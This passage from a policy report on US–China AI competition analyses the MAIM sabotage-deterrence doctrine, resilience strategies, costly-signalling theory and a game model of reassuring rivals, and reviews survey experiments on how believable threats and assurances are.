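
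| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | About 70% |
| China would then respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives a probability of about 25% that MAIM would hold the United States back. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that someone can think every step of the argument is more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

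The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's laboratories almost obsessively, unsure when the dangerous moment had come, and might attack because it misread what it saw. Arnold adds that fear of being attacked first would increase the pressure on both sides.

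Hendrycks and Khoja think that Rehman and colleagues blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. They argue that even without a doctrine, rational states would be tempted to attack an AI project that threatened their survival, and that agreed steps would be safer than improvised ones. They also reject the charge that MAIM is coercive, because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage in response as self-defence.

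Both sides' arguments depend on what governments would do without MAIM. If they would sabotage each other anyway, a shared understanding of the escalation ladder would probably help. If they would otherwise tolerate a rival's progress, as the United States and China have so far, a doctrine that made sabotage seem normal would add a danger. Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of such sabotage, a change that could be hard to reverse if their forecast proved wrong.

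Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI. They rate a world of mutual sabotage threats as having a medium risk of losing control of AI, because development would be slower, but a high risk of war. For a world of lightly regulated private companies, much like the present one, they rate the risk of war as medium and the risk of losing control as high. They favour an internationally agreed halt over both.

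### Making restraint worthwhile

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state loses much the same thing by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. It may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

Restraint becomes more attractive if the rival is also holding back. In the earlier example, staying out of the race was worth 0. If staying out meant that the rival would win, it might be worth −10, and sabotage would need about a 182% chance of success to make staying out the better choice. Even the threat of certain sabotage could not then deter the state by itself.

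Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also agree to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be much more likely to retaliate than to back down.

This assurance is harder to give because Hendrycks and colleagues recommend combining MAIM with efforts to keep advanced chips away from rivals and stay competitive in AI. China's government already sees American chip controls as an attempt to hold it back. If Washington demanded restraint while keeping those controls, officials in Beijing could easily conclude that China would fall behind whether or not it complied.

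### How far the nuclear comparison holds

MAIM's name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In both cases, each side can seriously harm something the other values, and neither has to trust the other's intentions. MAIM and MAD differ mainly in what triggers the response and when it comes.

| | MAD | MAIM |
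|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | Progress towards AI dominance |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What each side must protect | Its own nuclear forces | Its ability to disrupt the other's AI |
| What must stay vulnerable | Both countries | Both countries' AI projects |

MAIM would punish a state for acquiring a weapon, whereas MAD punishes it for using one. A government with a secure second strike can wait during a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to attack, since a rival that reaches superintelligence first might be able to block any later attack. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

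Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear mutual assured destruction work differently. They call the parallel a teaching aid and say that MAIM should not have to meet the same standard, partly because it needs to last only some years, until states can set up a more reliable system of inspection. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison.

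That comparison is more accurate but less encouraging, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and China and the United States can. The United States also held back from attacking the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes. Nuclear deterrence has prevented the use of nuclear weapons much more reliably than the threat of preventive attack has stopped new countries from building them.

The two also differ in whether an attacker must be identified. A nuclear power must know whom to retaliate against, but Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not require this, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible. That is true of deterrence by denial, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and anonymous sabotage would do this poorly. The developer might mistake it for an accident or a crime, or blame the wrong country, and would not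 know what it had to stop doing.

### Resilience instead of threats

In an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sets out three ways for a state to prevent attacks on its AI projects: protect the projects so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something that makes peace more attractive, such as openness or shared technology. A state can't easily threaten retaliation for covert sabotage because it may not know who did it, but protection works even when the attacker is unknown.

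RAND's Rideout strategy, which Mueller developed with David Frelinger, relies mainly on protection. It draws on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Once the superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, or "ride it out", neither had to launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack. An AI industry that could keep working after sabotage would similarly give American leaders time to find out what had happened and choose a response. The strategy is meant to work however AI develops, so no one has to predict when AGI will arrive.

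Resilience also makes an attack less tempting. In the earlier calculation, if leaders expect no later war and a preventive attack has a 40% chance of success, it makes sense only if they fear a loss at least five times as large as the losses from fighting. If resilience cuts that chance to 20%, the loss they fear must be at least ten times as large.

Mazarr's plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

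- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make society as a whole harder to disrupt, with much better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure and plans for working through emergencies.

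The fourth part matters most to him. He wants potential attackers to know that the United States could absorb an AI-enabled attack and still retaliate. He admits that the first part would achieve little by itself, because the two countries don't trust each other enough to rely on promises.

Mazarr bases his plan on a different forecast from Hendrycks and colleagues. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Like Fearon, he expects a delay before new AI capabilities turn into power, and he thinks it would often last years. On this view, the main dangers on the way are separate accidents and attacks, many of them by terrorists or criminals, and sabotaging another country's data centres would do nothing about those. Jackson (2026) makes a related argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describing AI competition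 partly as a marathon in which countries accumulate benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so that good risk management becomes an advantage over rivals.

Resilience also has weaknesses. Outsiders cannot stop a well-protected AI project, even if its makers are losing control of it or preparing to use it against others. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would lead to panic. Mazarr himself says that his reasoning could change if a single clear threshold appeared and one side suddenly faced defeat. Chinese leaders may also find it hard to tell his third part, an American effort never to fall behind, from an effort to win.

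The two approaches conflict most directly over security. Barnett and Scher note that mutual sabotage requires laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not so secure that rival governments cannot see or disrupt their work. Probably no one could keep security within such a narrow range. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, while a government following Mazarr or the Rideout strategy would want the strongest security it could get. American companies have commercial reasons to prevent theft, especially if they believe Chinese competitors are copying their models, so they are more likely to move towards resilience than to leave themselves vulnerable for the sake of deterrence.

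## Do visible costs reassure rivals better than words?

Visible costs reassure a rival better than words only if the leading state would incur them by misusing its advantage. A sacrifice the state makes regardless of what it does later, even a large public one, is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is far ahead. Words are weak evidence too, but they can persuade a rival that is already close to deciding it can safely wait. These conclusions rest mainly on a game-theory model by Patell and Guest, and some of its assumptions are hard to satisfy.

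### Why rivals discount promises

A government that plans to exploit a lead in AI has at least as much reason to promise restraint as one that doesn't. Both want their rivals to hold back while they finish the work. If both would make the same promise, a rival can't use it to tell which kind of government it faces.

Words alone can sometimes convey useful information. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) describes a well-known result by the economists Crawford and Sobel that talk can convey more precise information when the speaker and the listener have more similar interests. Two governments that both want to prevent an AI accident have little reason to mislead each other about such an accident, but far more reason to do so about whether one of them would use AI to threaten the other's survival.

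Good behaviour can be as hard to interpret as words. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a hostile state whose power is growing will often cooperate while it is still weak, because revealing its aims early would lead others to oppose its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation with US-led institutions reflected its real goals, since a hostile China would also have had good reason to cooperate. If the United States now pulls far ahead in AI, Chinese observers will have the same difficulty interpreting American restraint.

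A rival also has to work out which goal explains an action. American officials justify their chip controls on security grounds, for example, but a government that wanted to hold back China's whole economy would probably do the same.

Yoder thinks threats are easier to make believable than assurances. A state bargaining over several disputes gains by being honest about which one it cares about most, because it is more believable when it gives up its chance of concessions on the others. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to defend West Berlin more convincing. A state offering reassurance instead has an incentive to present anything alarming it does as a minor matter.

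### From two costly signals to four

When words are not enough, a government can attach a cost to them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader can tie his hands by creating a cost that he will bear only if he breaks his word. For example, he can make a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking, and political scientists call such punishments audience costs. A leader can also sink costs by incurring them at once, as when he mobilises troops.

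Fearon studied how states show resolve, their willingness to fight for something. A sunk cost can show resolve well because a determined state gains more from being believed than a half-hearted one does. Suppose that a disputed island is worth 30 to a determined state and 5 to a half-hearted one, and that spending 10 on troops would persuade a challenger to leave it alone. The determined state would gain 20 overall by spending the money and the half-hearted one would lose 5, so only the determined state spends it.

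In the equilibrium of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling. Tying hands can commit a state by changing what it will want to do later, whereas sinking costs can only reveal what it already wants.

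Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two differences allow four combinations, and named the two that Fearon had left out.

Installment costs are ones the sender will bear in the future whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, construction is a sunk cost and running the base is an installment cost. Quek estimates one such base in Europe costs about $260 million a year to run. A reducible cost is one the sender bears now but can recover by keeping its word. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated American families from the naval base at Guantanamo. The evacuation had an immediate cost, but it would have reduced American losses in a war, so it made his threat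 to fight more believable.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table's last column gives one of their examples for each.

| Signal | When does the sender pay? | Does the cost depend on what the sender does later? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test AI models |
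| Sunk cost | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Continued accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down or breaks its word. This definition fits tying hands and reducible costs, but senders bear sunk and installment costs even when they keep their word.

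These examples are also better evidence of careful development than of restraint towards rivals. A government could test its models thoroughly, pay for chip accounting for years, and still use a safe and well-understood AI system to attack another country. Chip accounting might reassure a rival by letting it check that no secret project is under way, but that reassurance would come from the information, and the expense would hardly matter.

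### A game about restraint

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's game so that the signalling state tries to show restraint instead of resolve. State A is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, and state B is afraid of what A will do with it. A is either restrained, which means that it would gain nothing by exploiting the advantage, or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B does not. The game has three steps:

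1. A decides whether to send a costly signal.
2. B sees what A has done and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
3. If B has waited, A obtains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back.

Patell and Guest use letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are illustrative and leave out the cost of any signal.

| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
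| B waits and A exploits its advantage | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B loses 10 by attacking. If it waits, it loses 100 when A exploits the advantage and nothing when A holds back. If *q* is the chance that A will exploit the advantage, B loses 100*q* on average by waiting, so it waits only if *q* is 10% or less. More generally, B waits if *q* is no greater than its loss from attacking divided by its loss when A exploits the advantage.

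Suppose state B thinks there is a 30% chance that state A is aggressive. Without a signal, B expects to lose 30 by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it attacks, even though there is a 70% chance that A means no harm. A therefore has good reason to look for a signal of restraint that B will believe, whether A is restrained or aggressive.

### Only a cost that depends on misuse restrains

The next table gives an aggressive A's payoffs if B waits and the signal costs 50.

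| Type of cost | A exploits | A holds back | A's gain from exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tying hands | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Installment cost | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Reducible cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ties its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it exploits the advantage. A penalty of 40 would still leave an aggressive A with a gain of 10, so it would accept the penalty, wait for the advantage and then exploit it. With a penalty of 50 or more, it has nothing to gain from doing so. At exactly 50 it is indifferent, and by assumption it holds back. Both kinds of A then accept the penalty and keep their word, and B can safely wait. This works only if A also expects B to attack if A refuses the penalty, which is reasonable if B would take a refusal as a sign of bad intentions.

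B learns nothing about A's intentions from this, because both kinds of A do the same thing. B waits because it knows that the penalty, which is a commitment in Martin's sense, will make even an aggressive A hold back.

In this model, a sunk cost can't reassure B, because it leaves A's gain from exploitation at 50 and can't show B that A is restrained. A restrained A would lose 10 if B attacked, so it will give up at most 10 to prevent an attack. An aggressive A would give up as much as 60, because B's trust saves it from losing 10 and also lets it gain 50 later. An aggressive A will therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained one would make. Only an aggressive A would find it worthwhile to give up between 10 and 60, so a sacrifice in that range should make B more suspicious.

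The same kind of signal fails here because the dishonest state gains the most from being believed, whereas in the island example the honest state did. Patell and Guest allow one partial exception, which is that a sunk cost could strengthen a separate promise if voters would be angrier at a leader who broke his word after spending a lot of public money on it. The prospect of that anger would restrain him because he could avoid it by keeping the promise.

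Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs, and A might also stop paying them once it was far ahead.

A reducible cost works like a penalty and has to be just as large, but A bears it in advance and recovers it by holding back. This is riskier for A because, if B attacks anyway, A loses the 50 as well as the 10 from the war, whereas a state that had only tied its hands would lose 10. But B has more reason to believe in the cost, because it doesn't have to wonder whether anyone will be able to impose it on A later.

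Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, notes that cities in ancient Greece sometimes exchanged hostages to make a peace agreement more believable. Each side handed over something valuable at the start and would lose it by breaking the agreement.

### When a signal does reveal intentions

Patell and Guest found one special case in which a penalty separates restrained states from aggressive ones. In this case, an aggressive A also loses something by holding back, perhaps because it expects B to build its own powerful AI and overtake it.

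Suppose an aggressive A loses 20 by holding back, and the penalty for exploiting its advantage is 65. If it accepted the penalty, it would lose a net 15 by exploiting the advantage or 20 by holding back, so it would rather refuse and lose 10 in a war. A restrained A accepts because it never expects to incur the penalty, so B can tell the two apart. For this to work with these payoffs, the penalty must be at least 60, which is the gain from exploitation plus the loss from war, and an aggressive A must lose at least 10 by holding back.

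This special case is worse for peace than the ordinary one. An aggressive A refuses the penalty, which reveals its aims to B, and B then attacks. A 30% chance that A is aggressive therefore means a 30% chance of war. When an aggressive A loses nothing by holding back, a penalty of 50 prevents war, although B never learns what A wanted. If A loses a little by holding back, say 5, a penalty of 55 has the same effect. A government that wants to avoid war should therefore care more about whether a penalty would stop an aggressive leader than about whether it would expose one.

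### Intentions can change

So far A's intentions have stayed the same throughout the game. In reality, a restrained government may lose power before the advantage arrives, or its leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem.

Suppose that B is certain A is restrained today but sees a 3% chance each year that A will turn permanently aggressive. If the advantage is three years away, the chance of exploitation is about 9%, and B waits. If it is four years away, the chance is about 11%, and B attacks. Even a signal that perfectly revealed A's present intentions would not prevent that attack.

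In an appendix, Patell and Guest say that changing intentions can also undo a penalty. In their model, though, this happens only if the later government would gain more from exploitation than it would lose to the penalty. For example, a penalty of 50 would still stop a new aggressive government that would gain 50, but not one that would gain 80.

Changing intentions are more dangerous in the special case. Suppose that a restrained A accepts the penalty of 65 and then turns aggressive. It now loses 15 if it exploits the advantage and 20 if it holds back, so it exploits the advantage. Only a penalty of at least 70 would prevent this. A state that wants to reassure its rivals for many years should set the penalty high enough to restrain the worst government it is likely to have, even if a much smaller one would restrain its present leaders.

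Fearon described a related difficulty in 1997, in a passage that Yoder quotes. He observed that leaders and circumstances change, so a long-term commitment is less closely tied to the leader who made it than a promise made during a crisis. He thought sunk costs might therefore be the only practical signal of long-term aims. If Patell and Guest are right, a state on course for a decisive advantage could not use sunk costs to show restraint.

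### When words can be enough

In the model, B is certain that A will get a decisive advantage. A real rival would be much less sure, so cheap talk would have a better chance of reassuring it.

Suppose B sees a 40% chance that A will obtain such an advantage and, as before, a 30% chance that A is aggressive. If the two are independent, the chance of exploitation is 12%. This is just above B's threshold of 10%, so B attacks.

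Now suppose that nine in ten restrained governments would give consistent assurances for several years, but only six in ten aggressive ones would do so, because officials in the others would contradict each other or boast at home. After such assurances, B should lower its estimate of the chance that A is aggressive from 30% to about 22%. The chance of exploitation falls to about 9%, and B waits. If B had been 80% sure that A would get the advantage, the same assurances would have lowered the chance of exploitation from 24% to about 18%, and B would still have attacked.

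With the same figures, if a government failed to give the assurances, B would put the chance that it was aggressive at about 63%, and the chance of exploitation would rise to about 25%. Assurances that do little to reassure a rival can therefore still be worth giving, because withholding them would alarm the rival.

These results depend on real governments being less disciplined than the players in the model. If every aggressive government could keep hiding its aims, B would learn nothing from the assurances. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic statements as noisy evidence that still has some value. They also think continued talks can help when intentions change, because recent assurances are better evidence of a government's present aims than old ones.

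Diplomacy can also raise the threshold. For example, if B expected to gain 5 from A's medical advances whenever A held back, it would wait as long as the chance of exploitation was no more than about 14%. The original 12% would then be low enough without any change in B's view of A's intentions. But B would have to believe another promise, that A would share the benefits.

### How much depends on the assumptions

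The 10% threshold depends on the payoffs and on the assumption that an attack always stops A. If an attack instead has a 40% chance of success, the figure used in the earlier calculations about preventive war, B attacks only if the chance of exploitation is above 25%. With the same 40% chance, B never attacks if it would lose 50 in a war, as it easily might in a nuclear war, even if it is certain that A will exploit its advantage.

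If B gives up only 2 to carry out a covert operation with the same 40% chance of success, it waits only if the chance of exploitation is 5% or less. A leader could therefore reassure its rival enough to prevent a war and still face sabotage.

A penalty that wouldn't deter every government can still keep the peace if the most ambitious governments are unlikely. A model with only two kinds of state hides this. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A would gain nothing by exploiting its advantage, a 22% chance that it would gain 50 and an 8% chance that it would gain 200. Stopping every possible A would take a penalty of 200, but a penalty of 50 would reduce the chance of exploitation from 30% to 8%, which is enough for B to wait.

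The model's assumption that B loses nothing if A holds back also makes reassurance look too easy. A leading state that spared its rival could still impose harsh terms, which is the bargaining problem Fearon and Powell described. If B expected to lose 15 under those terms, it would rather attack and lose 10, even if it fully trusted A not to threaten its survival.

The model also assumes that a restrained A can tie its hands without weakening itself. Yoder argues that such signals are rarely available to states trying to reassure a rival. A state that disarms to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others. For example, if the United States gave up an AI-built cyberweapon to reassure China, it would also be weaker against Russia. With the payoffs used here, a restrained A would rather risk the attack than send a signal that lowered its payoff by more than 10.

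Leaders may also be reluctant because they want to stay flexible. Reiter argues that governments have generally avoided tying their hands, during the Cold War and since, so they can stay out of the wrong war. His argument is about promises to fight, and a promise not to exploit an advantage would not draw a government into a war. Still, a government that values flexibility would probably dislike giving up its strongest weapons before it knew what its rivals would do.

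The most doubtful assumption is that a penalty will still hurt A once it has its advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If A would by then feel only a quarter of any penalty it had accepted, a penalty of 50 would count for 12.5, and A would have to accept one of 200 to feel the 50 needed.

Penalties that depend on other people's disapproval are especially likely to shrink. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Yoder adds that allies can impose a serious penalty only if they could realistically leave the alliance, and an ally that depends on the United States for its defence may have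 no alternative.

Patell and Guest think a country would still care somewhat about harm to its reputation, since it might prefer being admired and prosperous to ruling the world by force. They doubt this concern would be enough by itself.

Financial penalties have a similar problem. If powerful AI made the American economy many times larger, a sum that seems enormous today might become easy to give up. A penalty is more likely to reassure rivals if it grows with the leader's economy, or if it involves something the leader will still need and cannot easily take back, such as AI chips held in another country.

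## What do experiments show about costly and cheap signals?

Experiments suggest that a large cost makes a threat more believable, while a small one usually doesn't. Fewer experiments have tested promises of restraint, and in those the sender's record mattered only modestly. Most participants were ordinary Americans judging imaginary crises, so their answers are a rough guide at best to how Chinese leaders would judge an American lead in AI.

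### Costly threats

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three experiments on sunk costs. Participants played a deterrence game with real payoffs, either online or in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Quek randomly gave some senders more to gain from standing firm. A sender could threaten the receiver for free or pay 2, on a scale from 0 to 10, to back up the threat. Quek chose the payoffs so that, in theory, only a resolved sender would pay and a receiver who saw the payment would yield.

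The senders behaved much as the theory predicts, since the resolved ones paid more often. The receivers departed from the theory, because they were as likely to yield to a free threat as to a costly one. The free threat alone deterred 51% of them online and 56% in the laboratory. A government in the sender's position could easily think it had conveyed its resolve when it had not.

One possible explanation is that the cost was too small. Quek varied the cost in his later article on the four kinds of costly signal. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of signal at one cost, then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

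| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (could be chance) |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

For three of the four signals, a cost of 2 did no better than a free threat. Participants may have taken a small payment as a sign that X was half-hearted, as Fearon had suggested they would. Only the reducible cost, which X got back by carrying out its threat, made a difference even when small.

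The rows are hard to compare. A threat with a cost of 0 is free whatever the signal is called, yet the average rating of a free threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone must have shifted ratings by more than a point, which is more than most of the costs did. Ratings for reducible costs also had the most room to rise because they started lowest.

### How leaders read signals

Politicians seem to react to costly threats much as the public does. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs made a country look more resolved to the politicians and to a sample of the public. But how credible the politicians found these signals varied considerably with their general views of foreign policy, and little with their military and political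 experience.

This is a problem for a government planning a signal, because the same sacrifice may convince one foreign leader but not the next. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's attempts at reassurance, similarly argues that costly signaling theory can't explain which attempts they believe.

People also seem readier to believe signs of hostility than signs of conciliation. In *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022), a representative sample of Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as good evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials have the same bias, the United States would have to do much more to reassure them than it did to alarm them.

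### Why reassurance differs from bargaining

Nearly all of these experiments deal with threats, and Yoder argues that threats and reassurance follow different rules. He distinguishes them by what a dishonest state would misrepresent. In coercive bargaining, each side gains by exaggerating how much it wants what is in dispute and how hard it would fight for it. In reassurance, a state gains by making its goals look more compatible with its rival's than they are.

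A state has a reason to reassure its rival only if three conditions hold. The rival must be unsure about the state's goals. Those goals must not conflict so badly with the rival's that the state would rather take what it wants at once. And the rival must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state, for example by arming or attacking. The third condition holds for a leader in AI as long as its rivals can sabotage its programme, strike it or build up their own forces. If it became safe from all of these, it would have much less reason to reassure them.

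A government that buys weapons to support a threat can use them if war comes, but one that disarms to reassure a rival only makes itself more vulnerable. Honest states are therefore reluctant to send strong signals of good intent, and a dishonest state can copy the weak ones without giving up much.

Growing power makes a state's threats more credible and its reassurances less credible. A rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger, but one that cooperates now may only be waiting until then. A country that leads in AI counts as a rising state here if its advantage is still growing.

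Observers can underestimate or overestimate how threatening a state's goals are. In the 1930s Nazi Germany presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans, which made its aims look limited. In the late nineteenth century Britain faced the opposite difficulty with the United States. The two countries' broader goals turned out to be largely compatible, but this was hard to tell at the time because the United States kept high tariffs and quarrelled with Britain in the Western Hemisphere.

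Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. He suggests that if the rival keeps up some limited opposition whatever the rising state does, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Applied to AI, this would mean that China keeps hardening its networks and building its own models however reassuring Washington is, and that Washington does not treat this as a rejection.

### Experiments on assurances

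In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested a promise of restraint that came with a threat. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens to pressure American forces in the area if it refuses.

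The researchers varied two facts at random. Some participants read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept an earlier agreement to divide other islands with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then rated from 0 to 4 how likely China was to keep its promise and how likely it was to carry out its threat.

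| | Belief in China's promise | Belief in China's threat |
|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | −0.18 | +0.40 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | +0.34 | No clear effect |

Power thus made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. Reid Pauly calls this the "assurance dilemma" in his book *The Art of Coercion*, according to Brown University. A record of keeping its word made China's promise more believable without weakening its threat. Participants who read about such a record were also about 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

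A good record had a real but small effect. It raised the average belief in China's promise from 1.72 to 2.06, close to the middle of the scale, and explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Even when China had kept its word to Vietnam, the average participant thought it was about as likely as not to do so again.

History gives the same idea some support. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck worked to convince Germany's neighbours that it wanted nothing more, and Cebul and colleagues credit this with delaying an alliance between France and Russia. His successors lost the reputation he had built. More recently, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi sought American assurances against regime change before he gave up his nuclear programme, but in 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him.

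### Who punishes a broken promise?

In the scenario where China broke its promise to Vietnam, it had also behaved more aggressively, so participants may have been reacting to the aggression and not to the broken promise. A May 2024 experiment with 1,515 American adults separated the two. All participants read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

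The reminder lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale and cut the share of people who would probably believe them by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the share who would probably believe its commitments fell by 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. On other questions, such as whether people would still work with the country's government, the broken commitment often made no clear difference, and China did no worse than Japan.

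A state's promise of restraint is supposed to be believable partly because other countries would punish the state for breaking it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the Chinese would judge a broken American promise most harshly, while America's allies, whose cooperation it needs more, would be the most forgiving.

Domestic punishment for broken assurances is no more dependable. In a 2015 study, Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. A later study failed to replicate this result. Yoder reviewed such experiments and found that publics punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

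### When words carry information

Words alone deterred about half of the receivers in Quek's games, so cheap talk has some value. Two political scientists have explained why governments might be right to listen to it.

Anne Sartori argues that states usually tell the truth in diplomacy because they want others to believe them in the next dispute. A bluff may succeed in the current dispute, but if a state is caught bluffing, others are less likely to believe its later threats. In her best-known case, China in 1950, the government had failed to carry out threats over Taiwan. Sartori argues that this helped American officials dismiss China's warning that it would enter the Korean War, which it then did. The case fits her argument, although American commanders also had a low opinion of the Chinese army and might have ignored the warning anyway.

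Assurances failed in the same crisis. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist whom Cebul and colleagues cite, concluded that Mao stopped believing American promises of restraint once American troops crossed into North Korea.

Robert Trager argues that even a private threat is informative because making one is risky. The threatened state may arm, find allies or strike first, and a government that doesn't care much about the issue will not want to run those risks. In 1854, during the Crimean War, Austria demanded that Russia withdraw from what is now Romania. Russia withdrew but resented the demand for decades. Trager also used the British Empire's confidential diplomatic papers to study what governments learned from such exchanges.

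Trager's argument is less helpful to a state that wants to look harmless. A reassuring statement encourages the rival to relax, which is what a dishonest leader would want. The statement would be risky only if it harmed the leader's interests elsewhere. For example, an American promise not to use certain AI weapons in a war over Taiwan might embolden Beijing and alarm Taipei, and those risks would give Chinese officials more reason to take the promise seriously.

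Sartori's argument extends to assurances as long as the state will need others to believe it again. The argument is therefore more useful for a country six months ahead than for one about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Reassuring statements also seem to work better when a state's behaviour supports them. In another set of experiments, staff at American foreign policy think tanks and members of the public judged an imaginary rising power by its foreign aid and investment. Behaviour that respected the existing international order generally reduced the sense of threat more than similar statements did. But when the country's behaviour was already reassuring, adding such statements could reduce the sense of threat substantially further.

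### From islands to an AI lead

The stakes in these experiments are much lower than those of a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who wrongly trusts China in the island scenario loses some influence in the East China Sea, whereas a government that wrongly trusted the leader in AI might lose its independence.

As a rough calculation, suppose the five-point scale used by Cebul and colleagues runs from 0 to 100%. The good record then lowered the perceived chance of a broken promise from about 57% to 49%, a reduction of roughly one-seventh. In the earlier example, a rival waited only if it put the chance of exploitation at 10% or less. The same reduction would lower a rival's estimate from 11% to just over 9%, so it would wait, but a rival that started at 20% would still be at 17% and would attack. The benefit might be even smaller, because the experiment compared a good record with a bad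 one, and most states have neither on AI.

Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory experiments to compare the two main explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts. When power was going to shift, hiding or revealing private information made no significant difference. A signal that only revealed the leader's intentions might therefore do little to prevent an attack, even if the rival believed it. This fits Patell and Guest's model, in which a penalty for misuse keeps the peace by changing what the leader will want to do later.

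The findings about how people interpret signals will probably carry over to AI better than the numerical results. Foreign leaders will probably disagree about what a signal means, notice hostile acts more quickly than friendly ones, and trust a powerful country less. These tendencies don't depend on a dispute over islands, and each makes it harder for a country that leads in AI to reassure its rivals.

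## What could bind a state that already has the advantage?

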